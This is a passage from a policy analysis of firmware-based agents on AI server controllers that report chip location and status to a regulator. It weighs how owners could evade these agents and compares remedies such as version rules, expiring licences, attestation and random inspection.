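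Cutting the agent's connection takes even less skill. Networks fail and servers break, so a regulator can't treat every missed report as a violation. If 0.5% of the fleet's servers failed to report on an ordinary day, that would be 625 machines with 5,000 accelerators. If an owner unplugged 50 servers, the regulator would struggle to notice for a day or two. *Location Verification for AI Chips* proposes comparing measurements over hours or days before raising an alarm, which reduces false accusations but gives the owner that much time. Longer gaps in reporting are more informative, provided the regulator has a list of every machine that should be reporting.

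The owner is also unusually well placed to attack, because they already have the administrator passwords and physical access to the machine. Severity scores are generally lower for flaws that require an administrator's password or access to the host, and most of the 123 flaws in Moore's audit required a login. A flaw that security staff would reasonably leave until the next quarter could therefore be the most useful one to an owner attacking a governance agent. For example, an owner could have used Supermicro's faulty signature checks to install firmware that falsified the agent's reports.

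Tee and Happel (2026) warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might also extract the key that proves its identity. That person could then use a copy of the key to answer location checks from an approved country while the chip was somewhere else. Tee and Happel propose recognising each chip by measurable quirks of its hardware, so that a stolen key would not be enough to pass the checks.

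Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim for tamper evidence, as nuclear inspectors do, because nobody can promise to stop a government with full access to its own machines. That standard seems more realistic, but a BMC agent would still have trouble meeting it. The owner could alter any records the agent kept on the controller, so lasting evidence would have to be stored where the owner could not reach it.

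### Isolation against reporting

Standard security advice is to isolate BMCs on a management network, but an agent that reports to a regulator needs a route out. At Cloudflare, for example, the management networks are reachable only from inside each data centre, so an agent on one of its controllers could not contact an outside server unless the company made an exception.

The obvious compromise would be a gateway, a single machine inside the data centre that would forward the controllers' signed reports and accept nothing from outside. The signatures would stop the gateway's owner from altering a report, but the owner could still delete or delay one. The gateway would also have to be well maintained, because an intruder who took it over would be on the same network as every controller.

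Timed location checks don't work well through a gateway. Servers at known locations measure how long a chip takes to reply, usually repeat the measurement about 20 times, and use the shortest result. Light travels roughly 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so each extra millisecond on the round trip adds about 100 kilometres to the greatest possible distance. A gateway that added five milliseconds would add some 500 kilometres of uncertainty, whereas researchers have achieved an accuracy of about 100 kilometres in Europe. The proposal therefore relies on owners opening their firewalls to the checks, which may be acceptable on a GPU server's ordinary network connection but would be a poor idea on a management port.

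Enforcement makes the conflict worse because an agent that carries out orders to cap power or shut down has to accept or fetch commands, while one that only reports can work with outgoing messages. Eclypsium warns that an attacker who spread from one BMC across a management network could put thousands of servers into reboot loops that their operators could not stop remotely. A regulator's command channel would reach the controllers of every participating company, so an attacker who broke into it could do the same to servers at all of them. Given the present evidence about BMC security, the benefit of remote shutdown through the BMC seems unlikely to justify the risk.

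Two alternatives would leave the controllers isolated. A host agent such as Fleet Intelligence uses the server's ordinary connection but requires trusting an operating system that the owner controls. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data centre's clusters and the outside world, with no agent on individual servers. The condition of 125,000 BMCs would then matter much less, because the regulator would have to secure only the monitoring equipment at each site. But somebody would have to install that equipment, and the recorded traffic would need further checks before it could show whether the owner followed the rules.

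### One flaw or one key for the whole fleet

Sharing firmware makes updates easier. *nvidia-pcm* (2026) describes how NVIDIA had to build separate BMC images for AI servers that had most of their hardware in common, and replaced them with one image that detects which server it is running on. Engineers can now correct, test and sign a single image, which helps operators patch quickly. However, a flaw in the shared code is present in every variant, so an attacker who learns to exploit one variant may be able to exploit them all.

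Suppose a firmware product has a 5% chance each year of a flaw that defeats the agent before anyone can respond. If all 125,000 servers ran the same product, there would be a 5% chance of losing every agent at once. If ten unrelated products each ran on a tenth of the servers, the average loss would be the same. The chance that at least one product failed would rise to 40%, but each failure would affect only 12,500 servers, and the chance of losing the whole fleet would be negligible.

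A regulator could probably cope with losing a tenth of its reports, because the other servers would still be reporting and inspectors could visit the affected sites. If it lost every report, it would have nothing to compare. Ten products would cost more to maintain, though, and in practice they wouldn't be fully independent, because products from different makers often contain the same AMI code, web server or encryption library. If every maker had to include the same agent, that would be another shared component.

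Signing keys create a similar risk. Supermicro signs its BMC firmware, its startup code and the firmware for some of the small programmable chips on its boards. Someone who stole one of these keys would not need to find a flaw. An agent would add at least one more key, for signing its new versions. The more servers that trusted this key, the more a criminal or a hostile government would spend to get it.

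Makers can require several people to approve each signature and give each product line its own key. A stolen key would be especially hard to replace in one licensing design that Ansari describes, because the public keys are in the chip's permanent memory.

Honest mistakes can spread just as widely. If an agent update stopped BMCs from restarting and every server installed it on the same night, the accident would be serious. Careful operators therefore release updates in stages, starting with a few machines, and the waits between stages increase patch latency. A regulator that punished every delay would discourage staged releases.

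### Five remedies compared

No remedy deals with both careless and uncooperative owners on the servers already installed. The table gives a rough comparison.

| Remedy | Careless owner | Uncooperative owner | Installed servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-version rule | good reason to update | can falsify the version | most |
| Expiring permission | must update or lose computing power | strong only if the chip enforces it | few |
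| Attested report | reveals old or altered firmware | can go silent or try to extract keys | those with suitable hardware |
| Random inspection | finds widespread neglect | works at known sites | all |
| Newer servers only | leaves out the hardest machines | can use the machines left out | none of the older ones |

Under a minimum-version rule, a regulator would publish the oldest acceptable firmware for each model and a date by which owners had to install it. CISA's deadlines for federal agencies are a partial precedent. The regulator would have to maintain the list for hundreds of models, and owners would have to pay for more frequent maintenance. The deadline would also have to be achievable. If the fleet's owners had 60 days and kept patching at the pace of the basic case, about 83,000 servers would be in breach on the last day. The rule's greatest weakness is that it relies on a version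 number the controller reports about itself. Even if that number is accurate, the firmware may be insecure, since Supermicro's latest firmware had a faulty signature check for about a year. Where the maker has stopped releasing fixes, no version would be acceptable and the owner would have to retire the server.

If chips need licences that expire, an owner who delays an update or cuts the connection loses computing power. The regulator issues a signed licence for a limited period or amount of computing and grants a new one only if the chip's firmware is current. Without a new licence, the chip slows down or stops. According to Reuters, Foster was already planning a bill in 2025 that would have stopped unlicensed chips from starting. Petrie's 2024 paper on offline licensing, which *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) cites, proposed implementing such licences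 in firmware, and Koopmanschap and Barten found the idea in three of the eight plans for international agreements they compared. Ansari describes a later design in which thousands of small circuits on the chip each keep a usage allowance that falls with every authorised calculation. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100-sized chip.

Expiring permissions would disrupt some owners who had done nothing wrong. With 30-day permissions, the fleet would need about 4,200 renewals a day. If one in a thousand failed because of a network fault or a clerical error, roughly 1,500 servers a year would slow down or stop, and an outage at the licensing service could affect far more. *Location Verification for AI Chips* treats throttling as acceptable only after thorough testing of the system's accuracy and security. A more basic problem is that an owner who replaced a BMC's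 firmware could remove the timer. Owners could also remove it on any chip that lets them restore firmware from before the licence check, so expiring permissions probably need stronger rollback protection than the H100 has.

Attested reports would replace the version number the controller reports with a signed measurement of its firmware. Fleet Intelligence already does this for GPUs. Its agent collects signed measurements from each chip, and an NVIDIA service compares them with the expected values for that firmware and returns a pass or a fail, daily or on demand. It works on NVIDIA's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and it does not check the BMC. A regulator would need to run a similar service for BMCs and obtain reference values from every server maker. Signed measurements would reliably detect old firmware on a careless owner's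 servers if the regulator removed flawed versions from its approved list. They are less convincing when an owner can take the hardware apart in private, and they provide no information about a server that has stopped reporting.

Inspectors can read each BMC's flash chip directly, without relying on the agent. A small random sample is enough to detect widespread neglect. If 5% of the servers in the fleet had unacceptable firmware, a random sample of 59 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Detecting a small, deliberate violation takes a much larger sample. If one owner had tampered with 80 of the 125,000 servers, inspectors would need to examine about 4,600 for the same chance of finding one. Sampling within each site would work much better. If those 80 servers were in a data centre with 400, inspecting 14 there would be enough.

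Seven of the eight plans that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include on-site inspectors, but someone has to employ them. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the US export-control agency as having "extremely constrained resources". The Congressional Budget Office (2026) estimated that the whole Chip Security Act would cost the government about $12 million over the first few years, which would not pay for a large international inspectorate. Rehman's complaint about the bill is also serious, because the March text calls for "periodic" audits and an owner who knows the date can move or restore equipment beforehand. Inspectors also need a complete list of servers to sample from. No such list exists, and 3.36 million chips have small or unknown owners.

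Limiting the agent to newer servers would avoid the machines that can't support it. A regulator might accept only models with working secure boot, attestation and rollback protection, preferably after independently testing each one. The agent would then have a much better chance of staying intact, and the regulator would have fewer old firmware versions to track. However, older servers would not be covered, so an owner who wanted to avoid the agent could buy second-hand H100 servers, which remain powerful enough to train useful models.

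That gap would shrink as a share of total computing power. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the computing power of all installed NVIDIA chips doubles every ten months. If that continued for three years, the chips in use at the start would make up only about 8% of the total at the end, even if all of them were still running. But they would be just as powerful as before, so if AI developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power, the old servers would become more of a concern each year.
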